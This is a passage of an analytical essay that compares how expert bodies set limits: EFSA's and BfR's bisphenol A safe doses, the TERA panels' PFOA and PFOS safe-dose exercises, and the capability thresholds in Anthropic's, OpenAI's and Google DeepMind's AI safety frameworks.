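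Article 30 requires agencies to explain their differences, but not to decide which is right or work out how much each disagreement contributes. The report with the medicines agency gives no such breakdown. The article also doesn't bind bodies outside the EU, such as the FDA. *Amendments of Jutta PAULUS related to 2023/0455(COD)*, submitted to the European Parliament, proposed giving the two disagreeing bodies six months to produce their report.

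Britain's Committee on Toxicity is also outside the procedure, so it had to choose between the two figures itself. Its *Position paper on bisphenol A* (2024) rejected EFSA's safe dose and adopted BfR's 200 nanograms, and the committee kept that position in June 2026. It agreed with BfR that damage to male reproduction was the critical effect, as it had held in its own earlier assessments, and called the limit highly but not excessively conservative.

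The committee's support for 200 nanograms is weaker evidence than an independent calculation would be. The committee decided that assessing the whole literature would take too long to protect consumers in time, so it compared the existing assessments and searched for newer studies. One newer study reported effects in young male rats whose mothers had received 400 nanograms, about a hundredth of BfR's starting dose. The committee wanted more data before changing the limit.

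Policies on bisphenol A have differed less than the safety limits. The EU adopted a ban on the chemical in food packaging in December 2024. Britain's Food Standards Agency then consulted on a British ban until December 2025, although its scientific advisers had accepted a safe dose a thousand times higher than EFSA's.

### Dividing up the thousandfold gap

The published figures allow a rough estimate of what each step contributes. BfR's two starting doses were 26 and 50 micrograms, which have a geometric mean of 36. Its median conversion factor was 0.56 for both rats and mice. The lower ends of its intervals imply that its allowance for uncertainty was equivalent to dividing by about 120.

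| Step | EFSA | BfR | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting dose, micrograms | 0.53 | 36 | widens it 68 times |
| Conversion factor | 0.0155 | 0.56 | widens it 36 times |
| Division for uncertainty | 50 | about 120 | narrows it 2.4 times |
| Safe dose before rounding, micrograms | 0.00016 | 0.17 | about 1,000 times |

The gap could also be split differently, because BfR did not use a single conversion factor. With the low end of its range for rats, 0.11, conversion would widen the gap only 7 times, and the remaining factor that BfR applied for uncertainty would be about 24, less than EFSA's. The Committee on Toxicity's explanation is closer to this version. The committee puts the difference between the agencies' human doses at two orders of magnitude and attributes the rest of the gap to how they treated uncertainty.

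Much of the difference in conversion also comes from the choice of animal. EFSA's conversion factor for rats was 0.1656, more than ten times its factor for mice. If EFSA had started from BfR's two rat studies but kept its own rat factor and its division by 50, it would have reached safe doses of 0.09 and 0.17 micrograms, close to BfR's 0.2. The agencies could therefore have published similar limits even if they still disagreed about conversion and uncertainty.

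Method matters more when the same test is run in reverse. If BfR had accepted the mouse study but kept its own conversion factor and allowance for uncertainty, it would have reached a limit of about 2.5 nanograms, or 15 times EFSA's unrounded figure. Across the two tests, the choice of critical effect and study accounts for a factor of about 70 to 730, and the agencies' methods for a factor of about 1.4 to 15. On a logarithmic scale, the choice of effect and study accounts for roughly 60 to 95 per cent of the gap.

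EFSA and BfR both knew the key studies, so access to different evidence explains little of the gap between their limits. Caution in the calculations does not explain it either, because EFSA's extra factor of 2 widened the gap, but BfR's choice of the lower ends of its intervals narrowed it by more.

Caution probably matters more in choosing which effect to base the limit on. EFSA and the European Medicines Agency say they disagree about whether the scientific evidence is sufficient, but how much evidence is sufficient depends partly on how bad it would be to be wrong. An agency that thinks missing a real harm is much worse than restricting a harmless chemical should accept weaker proof that extra Th17 cells lead to disease. A better mouse experiment could reduce the uncertainty about that link, but the agencies could still disagree about how much proof to require.

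## Can new teams of experts narrow a wide gap between limits?

New teams can agree on a far narrower range than the agencies have, but in the best-documented attempt they did so by setting aside the studies behind the lowest limits. In 2023, three teams of scientists jointly put the safe dose of PFOA at 10 to 70 nanograms per kilogram of body weight a day. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had proposed 0.03 nanograms, 333 to 2,333 times lower, and confirmed that figure a year later.

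PFOA, or perfluorooctanoic acid, is an industrial chemical that manufacturers used for decades in making non-stick coatings. It barely breaks down in the environment, and people take years to excrete it. PFOS, a close relative, went into stain repellents and firefighting foam. These are the main safe doses for the two chemicals, in nanograms per kilogram a day:

| Body and year | PFOA | PFOS |
|---|---|---|
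| EPA, 2022 interim | 0.0015 | 0.0079 |
| EPA, 2023 draft and 2024 final | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| EFSA, 2020 | 0.63 (four chemicals together) | 0.63 (four chemicals together) |
| Health Canada, 2018 | 20 | 60 |
| Australia and New Zealand, 2017 | 160 | 20 |

The highest PFOA figure is more than 100,000 times the lowest, but the EPA has since replaced that lowest figure with one twenty times higher, which narrows the gap to about 5,300-fold. EFSA's limit isn't directly comparable with the others, because it covers the combined intake of PFOA, PFOS and two related chemicals. Canada and Australia have also tightened their drinking-water guidelines since setting these doses. In 2024 Health Canada replaced its separate limits for PFOA and PFOS in water with a single objective for 25 such chemicals, and in 2025 Australia cut its PFOA guideline from 560 to 200 nanograms per litre.

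The type of evidence explains more of the differences in the table than general caution does. The EPA and EFSA based their limits on studies of people, while Health Canada and Australia and New Zealand relied on animal experiments. Neither of the latter two is consistently more cautious, since Health Canada allows an eighth as much PFOA as Australia and New Zealand do, but three times as much PFOS.

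### Three teams and one joint answer

Toxicology Excellence for Risk Assessment (TERA), an American non-profit organisation, coordinated the attempt to narrow the gap. According to the meeting notes in TERA's *Range of the PFOA/S Safe Dose*, an open call for nominations produced an advisory committee. In October 2022 the committee decided to give separate groups the same tasks and tell the groups not to confer. The work involved 24 scientists from eight countries, and Burgoon and colleagues published the result in 2023.

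The teams first considered how PFOA causes harm in the body. They then looked for the critical effect and the studies that best measured it. Third, they used those studies to derive a safe dose for people. After each task, they met by video call, presented their findings and tried to reach a consensus before starting the next.

All three teams rejected the human studies as a basis for the limit, but they disagreed about the animal studies. By February 2023, Team 3 favoured liver effects in monkeys, which resemble people more closely than rodents do. Team 2 preferred poor growth in mouse offspring. Team 1 considered the evidence as a whole too weak to identify a critical effect, and cited the disagreement among agencies as a sign of this.

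They brought provisional safe doses to the next call, on 29 March. The notes give them in micrograms, converted here to nanograms:

| Team | Basis | Provisional safe dose |
|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | Two mouse studies, divided by 100 | 3,000 to 9,400 |
| Team 1 | The same studies, adjusted for how mice and people clear PFOA | 300 to 515,000 |
| Team 2 | Monkey and rodent studies | 11 to about 600 |
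| Team 3 | Liver effects in monkeys | No figure, but expected to be similar to Team 2's |

The highest of these estimates is about 47,000 times the lowest. Much of that gap comes from Team 1's second calculation, which apparently mixed up two separate adjustments. Without it, the estimates still range from 11 to 9,400 nanograms, a factor of about 850.

The participants concluded that the teams' positions appeared to overlap. Team 1's first range does not overlap with Team 2's. Team 1's second range does, but only between 300 and 600 nanograms, well above the published range of 10 to 70. Team 2's two main estimates, 270 from the monkeys and 300 from the mice, are also above the published range. The narrow final range therefore came from the joint discussion and the drafting that followed, not from three teams separately arriving at the same answer.

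On the March call, the participants agreed to use one study's estimate of the average rate at which people clear PFOA, allow a factor of about 9 for differences in clearance among people, and consider another factor of 3 for gaps in the evidence. The factor of 3 alone would lower Team 2's main estimates to 90 and 100. Some participants had argued for it because they thought nobody had tested PFOA across two generations of animals. After the call, several members pointed out that such a study existed in rats, and that the EPA had used it to justify adding no such factor.

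Only nine of the 24 team members were on that call. They left the range itself to a smaller group of volunteers, who were to send everyone a draft for review.

### Were the teams independent?

The committee planned to keep the teams apart, which would have made this a designed replication, but they met regularly and lost much of that separation. At the first joint call, in January 2023, before the teams had begun their second task of choosing the critical effect, nobody disagreed with a statement that changes in cholesterol and in vaccine response were irrelevant to setting a safe dose. When all three teams rejected the human studies in February, they were partly repeating a view they had already heard one another endorse.

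The teams also shared people and material. Six of the nine members of the advisory committee that designed the exercise served on the teams, two on each. Two consultancies each had staff on two teams. Therese Manning of Team 1 and Jackie Wright of Team 3 summarized the studies, and Team 1 based its February findings on their summary. Team 2's monkey estimate used a calculation by Laura Green of Team 3 and her colleague Edmund Crouch. An error in that calculation could have misled Teams 2 and 3.

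Recruitment is a more serious problem, because keeping the teams apart would not have solved it. Of the 24 members, 14 worked for consultancies, four came from universities and three from government, including retired staff. The other three came from industry and non-profit organisations. A consultant may have clients who would bear the cost of a stricter limit, but that doesn't show that any particular judgement was biased. Government scientists can also have commitments, especially to limits they helped to write.

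An open call can also unintentionally produce a one-sided group. The organisers described the wide gap between limits as a problem to solve through collaboration. A toxicologist who thinks the EPA's figure is right has less reason to volunteer for such a project than one who thinks it is far too low. Dividing the volunteers into three teams does not correct for who volunteered. Shekelle and colleagues, by contrast, drew their medical panels at random from lists of experts nominated by specialist societies.

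### The case against the human studies, and for them

The teams had several reasons for rejecting the human evidence. Most of it is observational, so people with more PFOA in their blood may differ in other ways, including their exposure to related chemicals. Some associations could also arise because a person's health affects how much PFOA stays in the blood. Several studies link PFOA to lower birth weight when researchers sample the mother's blood in the last three months of pregnancy, but not when they sample it earlier. A direct effect of PFOA on the baby's growth would not obviously produce that pattern.

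The teams also objected that the reported changes in cholesterol and vaccine antibodies are small and usually leave people within the normal range. They noted that heavily exposed workers did not seem to have weaker immune systems.

They gave some weight to the only clinical trial, in which patients took 50 to 1,200 milligrams of PFOA a week. For a 70-kilogram adult, even the lowest dose is about 100,000 nanograms per kilogram a day, more than three million times the EPA's limit. The patients showed no overt harm, and their cholesterol fell, whereas observational studies had linked PFOA to higher cholesterol. The trial is good evidence that these doses don't cause rapid, obvious poisoning, but it was short and could not show whether PFOA weakens an infant's response to a vaccine or slows fetal growth.

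The EPA based its 2024 limit on three effects in people: fewer antibodies after childhood vaccination, lower birth weight and higher cholesterol. EFSA used only the antibody effect. An agency that uses human data does not have to convert results from animals to people, a step that is especially uncertain for PFOA because rodents clear it much faster than people do. Human data also cover the levels people are exposed to. EFSA started from 17.5 nanograms of the four chemicals per millilitre of blood in one-year-olds. Team 2's benchmark for monkeys was 19 micrograms per millilitre of PFOA alone, about 1,100 times as much.

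Both agencies also treat a small average change as important if it affects a whole population. Suppose 5 per cent of children have too few antibodies to protect them, and antibody levels follow a normal distribution. If a chemical lowers every child's level by a fifth of a standard deviation, the unprotected share rises to about 7.4 per cent. Most children would still be in the normal range, and a doctor examining one of them would notice nothing. The teams therefore don't fully address the agencies' concern by arguing that the change has no clinical relevance, though they would address it by arguing that PFOA may not be the cause, if that argument is correct.

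Bodies that TERA did not recruit share some of the teams' doubts. According to TERA, the World Health Organization also concluded in a 2022 draft that the evidence was too uncertain to identify a critical effect. Britain's Committee on Toxicity saw considerable uncertainty in EFSA's derivation and in the biological meaning of the antibody change, though it could not suggest an alternative limit. These opinions are better evidence that the doubts are widely shared than a third TERA team's agreement would be, but neither supports the range of 10 to 70 nanograms.

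Experts have also argued in print about how many agencies use immune effects to set safe doses. Garvey and colleagues, reporting the findings of a separate expert panel, wrote that few safe doses for PFOA and PFOS are based on immune effects. Gloria Post, a scientist at New Jersey's environment department, objected, and they rejected her criticism in a published reply, *Dear Editor-in-Chief Dr. Roger O. McClellan*. A count of agencies could settle that argument, but it wouldn't show whether PFOA weakens the immune system.

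### An earlier exercise on how long PFOA stays in the body

Several of the same people had already taken part in a three-group exercise on PFOA's half-life, the time the body takes to clear half of the chemical. The half-life affects any limit calculated from a concentration in blood. If people clear PFOA twice as fast, they can take in twice as much each day and have the same amount in their blood.

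Campbell, Clewell and colleagues (2022), in *The Conundrum of the PFOA human half-life*, reported a majority opinion that the typical half-life is less than two years, with 1.3 years as the best single value. Zhang and colleagues had estimated that value from the PFOA in people's urine. The group preferred this method because most other studies measure how fast blood levels fall after a known exposure ends, and if people are still taking in PFOA from another source, their levels fall more slowly and the half-life looks too long.

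Two of the participants, Michael Dourson and Bernard Gadagbui, had proposed a half-life of 0.5 to 1.5 years the year before in *The Dilemma of Perfluorooctanoate (PFOA) Human Half-life*, and noted that this value would probably raise many regulatory limits. The group's best value fell within their range. They may have been right, but the exercise was not an independent test of their view.

Six scientists from outside the group disputed its conclusion. Post, Birnbaum and colleagues (2022), in *[Letter to the editor] The conundrum of the PFOA human half-life*, argued that there was no conundrum because studies of larger, highly exposed populations with longer follow-up reliably show a half-life above two years. They said the ratio of PFOA in blood to PFOA in drinking water also supports this.

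Their preference for highly exposed people partly addresses the concern about other sources. Suppose the true half-life is 1.3 years and everyday exposure alone keeps a person's blood level from falling below 2 units. Someone who starts at 8 units will have 3.5 after 2.6 years, and a researcher who ignores the everyday exposure will calculate a half-life of 2.2 years. Someone who starts at 100 units will have 26.5, which gives a more accurate 1.4 years. But people in a contaminated town may keep taking in more than the usual amount, for example from food grown there.

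The group defended its conclusion in *Response to letter to editor* (2022). Post and colleagues worked at two state agencies and three universities, while several of the half-life authors worked for consultancies. Three groups recruited by one organisation had produced a majority for a half-life below two years, but six qualified people outside that organisation found that the evidence strongly favoured a longer one.

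The half-life result also affected the exercise on safe doses. In March 2023, Team 2 initially used a clearance rate that Post had reported in a review. A participant cited the half-life paper and asked whether the rate from Zhang and colleagues would be better. Harvey Clewell, a co-author of that paper who was presenting for Team 2, agreed. The participants then adopted the Zhang rate for everyone. The choice between human and animal studies affects the limit far more than this change, which probably had a modest effect because shortening the half-life from 2.6 years to 1.3 only doubles the safe dose.

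### The repetition for PFOS

TERA's project repeated the exercise for PFOS in 2024, again with three groups. Of the 26 members, 21 had served on the PFOA teams. The groups again rejected the human studies and again compared their findings between tasks. The repetition is a reasonable test of whether these scientists apply the same standards to a similar chemical, but it provides little evidence about whether other scientists would.

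The groups had less to disagree about this time. In May, Groups 2 and 3 both favoured liver effects in monkeys and developmental effects in rodents, and Group 1 leaned the same way but had no clear consensus. Group 2 then presented a list of five animal studies. In June, Group 1 had no particular view on which of them to use. When the organisers asked for additions in July, nobody offered any, and the project adopted Group 2's list. The final agreement was therefore closer to one group's proposal going unopposed than to three groups choosing the same studies.

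For PFOS, however, the scientists used a half-life of 2.88 years, from a study of 114 people in Ronneby, Sweden, whose drinking water had been contaminated for decades. For PFOA, Post and colleagues had recommended studies of highly exposed people, while the half-life group had preferred urine measurements. A plausible reason for treating the two chemicals differently is that more PFOS leaves the body through bile, which a urine test misses. Still, the choice shows they were willing to trust a study of a contaminated community when they had no better method.

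### Recruiting from opposing schools

On a logarithmic scale, the teams' final range is less than one unit wide, but its nearest end is about two and a half units from the EPA's limit. Comparing the teams' results with one another would not reveal this gap. All 24 scientists volunteered through one recruitment process, so the panel effect in this case is common to the whole pool. Anything they shared because of that process would remain even if TERA had convened ten teams and averaged their results.

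A more informative exercise would include people known to disagree. Post and colleagues had published their letter before the advisory committee first met to plan the safe-dose work, so the organisers could easily have identified at least six critics. None of the six is listed as a team member, although Team 1 used a mouse study led by one of them, Jamie DeWitt. TERA does not say whether it invited them. If critics decline, the organisers could ask the EPA, EFSA or a scientific society to nominate a team.

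Teams from opposing schools of thought would need to record their own safe doses before meeting. Otherwise, a compromise could look like independent agreement. Each team could then do a second calculation using the evidence the other side prefers. Scientists who favour the human studies would derive a limit from the animal experiments, and those who reject the human studies would derive one as if they accepted that evidence.

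If both sides reached similar limits from the same evidence, their dispute would be about whether the human studies are good enough to use. The authority that commissioned both sides could then decide how much proof it requires, or pay for a study designed to rule out the alternative explanations. If their limits still differed widely, changing the evidence alone would not close the gap. The March 2023 figures suggest this could happen, since Teams 1 and 2 both relied on animal studies and still proposed safe doses ranging from 11 to 9,400 nanograms before they settled on a common method.

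## Do AI developers' written thresholds describe the same level of danger?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's written thresholds are most alike for models that could help people with modest skills or resources use known biological or chemical weapons. Even there, the wording is too vague to show whether the companies would draw the line at the same point. They differ more clearly over novel weapons and cyberattacks. For automated AI research, two of the companies set numerical thresholds, one at a twofold acceleration and the other at a fivefold acceleration.

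Most capability thresholds are sentences rather than numbers, so a reader has to compare them part by part: who gets help, what baseline that help is measured against, what it helps them do, and how much harm would result.

### What a safety framework does

Developers publish their thresholds in safety frameworks, which are plans for handling models that may become dangerous. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains the principle as an if-then commitment. If a model exceeds a certain level of capability, then the company introduces stricter safeguards, for example against misuse or theft of the model. Anthropic published the first such plan in September 2023.

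The required response varies by company. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, and it must halt further development until it has specified them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), last revised in July, separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic states that it cannot promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), revised in April, has Critical levels for severe risks and new, lower Tracked levels that trigger a lighter response.

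These differences could lead two teams with the same view of a danger to write different thresholds. A team that knows development would stop if a model crossed the threshold has a reason to set it high or word it loosely. A team whose company would only add some monitoring has less reason to avoid a low threshold.

### Who writes the thresholds

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews and approves the accounts of possible harm on which each threshold is based. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated member of staff propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting a separate trust. Google DeepMind is less open about its process. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research institute GovAI, criticises the company for not explaining who makes which decisions or what happens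 when internal teams disagree.

Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis, but none of the three companies publishes votes or individual ratings. Outsiders therefore can't estimate the panel effect for a capability threshold, or even how much the experts within a team differ. An examining board with one panel can at least measure how much its judges differ.

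Any difference between two companies' thresholds therefore reflects company method and commercial interest as well as expert judgement. Similarities are also hard to interpret, because the companies, like the chemical agencies, read one another's work. OpenAI says Meta's framework informed its criteria for choosing which capabilities to track. Google DeepMind refers readers to Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks and to reports by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

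A designed replication would avoid most of these problems by giving two separate teams the same account of a danger and having each write a threshold for it. Nobody appears to have published such a study, so all the evidence comes from natural comparisons.

Anthropic promises an external review when one of its risk reports covers a model past its automated-research threshold and leaves out important information. The reviewer would comment on Anthropic's reasoning and could disagree publicly, but would not independently set a threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls the risk reports a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

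### Counting what the frameworks have in common

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies. METR is a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, and it introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. It counted how many of the twelve contain each of nine elements:

| Element | Frameworks |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Security against theft of the model | 11 |
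| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing that draws out a model's full capabilities | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Accountability | 12 |
| Plans to update the framework | 12 |

The count shows that the companies have settled on a common outline, but it can't show whether they agree on how much danger is too much. Similarly, counting the agencies that have set a safe dose for bisphenol A wouldn't reveal that two of those doses differ by a factor of a thousand. METR cautions that each policy is unique and that some differ substantially. Its comparison also predates the current versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks.

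The passages METR quotes show that the same word can mean different things to different companies. OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a "novice". Microsoft gives someone with a "STEM education" (science, technology, engineering or mathematics) as an example of a medium-skilled person. A recent biology graduate could therefore be a novice under OpenAI's definition and medium-skilled under Microsoft's.

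The names of the levels don't match either. Microsoft classes a model as Critical if it makes it much easier for a low-skilled person to develop and deliver a known weapon. OpenAI classes a model that helps novices create known threats as High, the lower of its two levels. The companies may only have named their levels differently, so the labels alone don't show that Microsoft considers this capability more dangerous than OpenAI does.

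### Known weapons and people with limited means

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a threshold for help with known biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic calls its threshold CB-1. The Google DeepMind column uses the September 2025 wording that METR quotes. According to the GovAI commentary, the April 2026 version still concerns low- to medium-resourced actors and severe harm.

| | Anthropic, CB-1 | OpenAI, High | Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 |
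|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Low- to medium-resourced actors |
| Compared with what | Not stated | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | No generative AI |
| To do what | Create or obtain, and deploy, a weapon | Create known threats | Carry out "reference scenarios" |
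| Scale of harm | Serious potential for catastrophic damage | Not in the threshold itself | Severe |

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the three companies have converged on the same general meaning at this level, but calls the convergence "only textual". It infers from Google DeepMind's phrase about resources that the company has a similar level of expertise in mind. That inference is weak because money and skill differ. A skilled student with no money fits OpenAI's description much better than a wealthy group with no scientists. Google DeepMind's threshold also covers radiological and nuclear weapons, which the other two leave out.

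The choice of baseline can decide whether a model counts as dangerous. Suppose that 1 in 100 people with basic training could complete a dangerous task using the tools of 2021, 4 in 100 using AI models already on the market, and 5 in 100 using a new model. The new model increases the success rate fivefold compared with the tools of 2021, but by a quarter compared with existing models. OpenAI's wording requires a comparison with the tools of 2021, Google DeepMind's probably leads to much the same result, and Anthropic's allows either baseline.

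A fixed baseline also keeps the threshold from rising as models improve. If each model were compared only with the previous one, a series of small improvements could produce a dangerous model without any single improvement being large enough to reach the threshold. Google DeepMind uses a fixed baseline for its threshold, but when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider what other companies' public models can already do.

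The thresholds also cover different tasks. On a literal reading, a model that helps someone create a weapon but not deploy it could reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching Anthropic's. The companies may not have intended this difference, but anyone applying the text would have to decide whether it matters.

The largest measurable gap is in the scale of harm. In its framework, OpenAI counts harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people or a billion dollars, as Anterola and colleagues summarise it. OpenAI's threshold is at least 200 times higher for money and, if "thousands" means at least 2,000, at least 40 times higher for people.

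Anthropic declines to adopt any legal definition. Its examples of catastrophic risk are threats to human existence and the destabilisation of global systems, which suggests a higher threshold than OpenAI's. An attack that killed 500 people would be catastrophic under the Californian law, but not under OpenAI's definition and probably not under Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document that it wrote with legal requirements in mind, warns that the company's older framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

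Google DeepMind gives no figure for "severe" harm that would allow a comparison with either. Its new Tracked level for these weapons applies to "significant" harm and its Critical level to "severe" harm. According to the GovAI commentary, this is the only difference between the two levels, and the framework doesn't explain what it means in practice. Two teams inside the company could place the same model at different levels if they interpreted either word differently.

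All three thresholds also depend on how much help counts. Anthropic uses the word "significantly", OpenAI uses "meaningful", and Google DeepMind refers to "uplift" that adds to expected harm. Suppose a trial shows that a model raises people's success rate from 2 to 4 per cent. One expert may call that significant because the rate doubled, while another may call it minor because 96 per cent still failed. They would disagree about the threshold even though they agreed about the evidence. British medical judges had the same difficulty when a short description of borderline students led them to imagine those students in quite different ways.

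Anthropic wrote of its CB-1 threshold that "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes this threshold", as Anterola and colleagues quote from the April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the report released with the model. Anthropic's changelog records no substantive change to CB-1 since then. If the team that wrote a threshold can't confidently tell whether a model passes it, outsiders can't establish that another company's threshold describes the same level of danger.

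As their similar wording suggests, the companies still agree that danger begins well before a model can invent a new weapon, and that help for people who are not leading experts matters. Their thresholds probably fall in the same general range, but that range could be wide.

### Novel weapons

Anthropic's CB-2 threshold and OpenAI's Critical level both cover novel weapons. Anterola and colleagues found no published equivalent at Google DeepMind.

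| | Anthropic, CB-2 | OpenAI, Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone |
| Compared with what | A world with, for example, only the best AI models of 2023 | Not stated |
| To do what | Complete work on a novel weapon that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists | Develop a novel threat, or complete the production of a regulated or novel biological one |
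| Scale of harm | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Comparable, for example, to the most dangerous class of agents on a US government list |

The two companies have similar amounts of harm in mind, since OpenAI associates its threshold with a risk of millions of deaths. The thresholds differ more in what a model must be able to do. A model that could produce a known, regulated agent without human help would reach OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's, because the agent would not be new. A model that let a team of recent PhDs work without a leading specialist would reach Anthropic's, and probably OpenAI's if the team counts as expert. On a literal reading, OpenAI's threshold is therefore easier to cross.

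If a model reaches OpenAI's threshold, the company's framework requires it to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's own plan is to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers. Because OpenAI's requirement is stricter, OpenAI has a stronger incentive to interpret its wording narrowly.

Anthropic has changed this threshold twice since March 2025. At first it covered models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. By April 2026, it referred to "significant help" for people working on novel weapons. Anthropic acknowledged in the Opus 4.7 system card that many models already met that description "at face value", but argued that this reading did not match the risks its policy was meant to address. In May, Anthropic replaced the wording with the current test of whether a model can substitute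 for scarce experts.

The new wording raises the threshold in one respect and lowers it in another. A model must now be able to substitute for a leading specialist, which is harder than giving significant help. But the threshold now includes weapons that cause damage comparable to COVID-19, while the earlier version, as Anterola and colleagues quote it, covered only damage "far beyond COVID-19".

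Anthropic says it made the change because the old text did not express what it meant. If so, the company's judgement of the danger may have stayed the same while its written threshold moved. Comparing two companies' thresholds can mislead in the same way, because the texts may differ more or less than the judgements behind them. An outsider also can't rule out that a company revises a threshold because a model is about to cross it. A second panel that worked only from the original account of the danger could help show whether a revision corrected the text or accommodated the model.

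### Cyberattacks

OpenAI's policy defines its threshold for cyberattacks by what a model can do, Google DeepMind's defines it by the harm to expect, and Anthropic's has no threshold for cyberattacks.

OpenAI's High level covers models that remove bottlenecks to large-scale operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Its Critical level covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. Neither level specifies an attacker, a baseline year or an amount of damage. Google DeepMind's September 2025 wording covers models that provide enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". It specifies the harm but not what the model must be able to do.

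Expected harm depends on more than the model. Anterola and colleagues calculate it for each type of attack by multiplying three quantities:

expected annual harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year, succeed in 1 per cent of them, and cause 50 million dollars of damage each time. The expected harm is 500 million dollars a year. If a new model doubles both the number of attempts and the success rate, the harm rises to 2 billion, an increase of 1.5 billion. If defenders then improve their systems and the success rate falls back to 1 per cent, the harm is 1 billion, an increase of 500 million over the original level.

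A threshold at an additional 1 billion dollars would apply to the model in the first case but not in the second, although the model's abilities are the same. A threshold based on capability would usually apply in both cases or in neither. Anterola and colleagues note that, for this reason, a model can reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. They also write that the two thresholds describe roughly the same harm, but that is harder to support because OpenAI does not state an amount of harm for its High level and Google DeepMind does not put a number on "severe".

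The word "severe" can describe very different amounts of harm. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about 500 billion dollars a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 100 billion to 1 trillion. OpenAI's general definition of severe harm, hundreds of billions of dollars, is therefore about as large as the annual cost of all cybercrime. The billion-dollar threshold in SB 53 is about 0.2 per cent of that cost, though the comparison is rough because the law concerns single incidents.

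In its 2025 policy, Anthropic discussed cyberattacks but said the exact threshold was not yet clear. It removed the category when it rewrote the policy in February 2026 and did not restore it in the July version. Anthropic still tests models for these abilities, according to Anterola and colleagues, but no result automatically requires safeguards under the policy. Outsiders therefore have no Anthropic threshold for cyberattacks to compare with other developers' thresholds, though this doesn't mean that Anthropic considers cyberattacks harmless.

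OpenAI has explained its Critical threshold in terms that are easier to satisfy than those in its framework. When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its model Astra had reached the threshold, its *Path to Astra* described the threshold as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". The framework says "without human intervention", so a model that needed a person's help once or twice would fit the explanation but not the framework. The framework also specifies flaws of every severity level and critical systems, and the explanation mentions neither. OpenAI probably meant only to put the threshold in plain language.

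The wording may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is revising its framework because models are approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. Most of the text dates from 2023, so OpenAI's staff wrote much of it before seeing a model with such abilities.

### Automated AI research

The companies also worry about models that speed up AI research, because other dangerous capabilities could then arrive faster than safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI each set a threshold for this risk, which a model can meet in either of two ways.

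| | Anthropic | OpenAI, Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing researchers | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost | A superhuman research-scientist agent |
| Speeding up progress | AI capabilities advance at twice the baseline rate, plausibly because of automation | A new generation of model takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

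Anthropic's and OpenAI's definitions of speed are the closest thing in AI to two agencies' safe doses for the same substance. If both companies measured from the pace of progress in 2024, Anthropic's threshold would be twice that pace and OpenAI's would be five times. OpenAI gives the example of a generation of models that takes four weeks, which at five times the pace implies about 20 weeks in 2024. If AI cut those 20 weeks to seven, progress would be nearly three times as fast, so Anthropic's threshold would probably apply and OpenAI's would not.

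The baselines differ, though. Anthropic compares the current rate with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended rate it has seen without such help. If the higher of these were one and a half times the 2024 pace, Anthropic's threshold would be three times the 2024 pace, and the disputed range would shrink to between three and five times the 2024 pace.

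The size of the gap between the two thresholds also depends on the scale used. Anthropic illustrates a doubled rate of progress with a baseline year in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple, for a ninefold gain overall. Two years of such progress in one year would multiply the baseline by 81 (9 × 9), and five years in one would multiply it by about 59,000 (9⁵). The thresholds differ by a factor of 2.5 in speed, but their gains after a full year would differ by a factor of 729.

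The definitions based on replacing researchers are harder to rank. A superhuman agent that cost a hundred times as much as a human researcher could meet OpenAI's definition but exceed Anthropic's cost limit. A large group of affordable agents that only matched Anthropic's staff could meet Anthropic's definition but not OpenAI's.

Each company also measures models partly against its own workforce. Anthropic asks whether models could replace its own researchers. OpenAI's lower threshold, called High, applies when a model is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. Google DeepMind has levels for models that substantially accelerate or automate AI development, and may use its own progress as part of judging whether a model has reached them. The same model could replace the staff of one company and not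 another, so it could cross one company's threshold and not another's even if the wording were identical.

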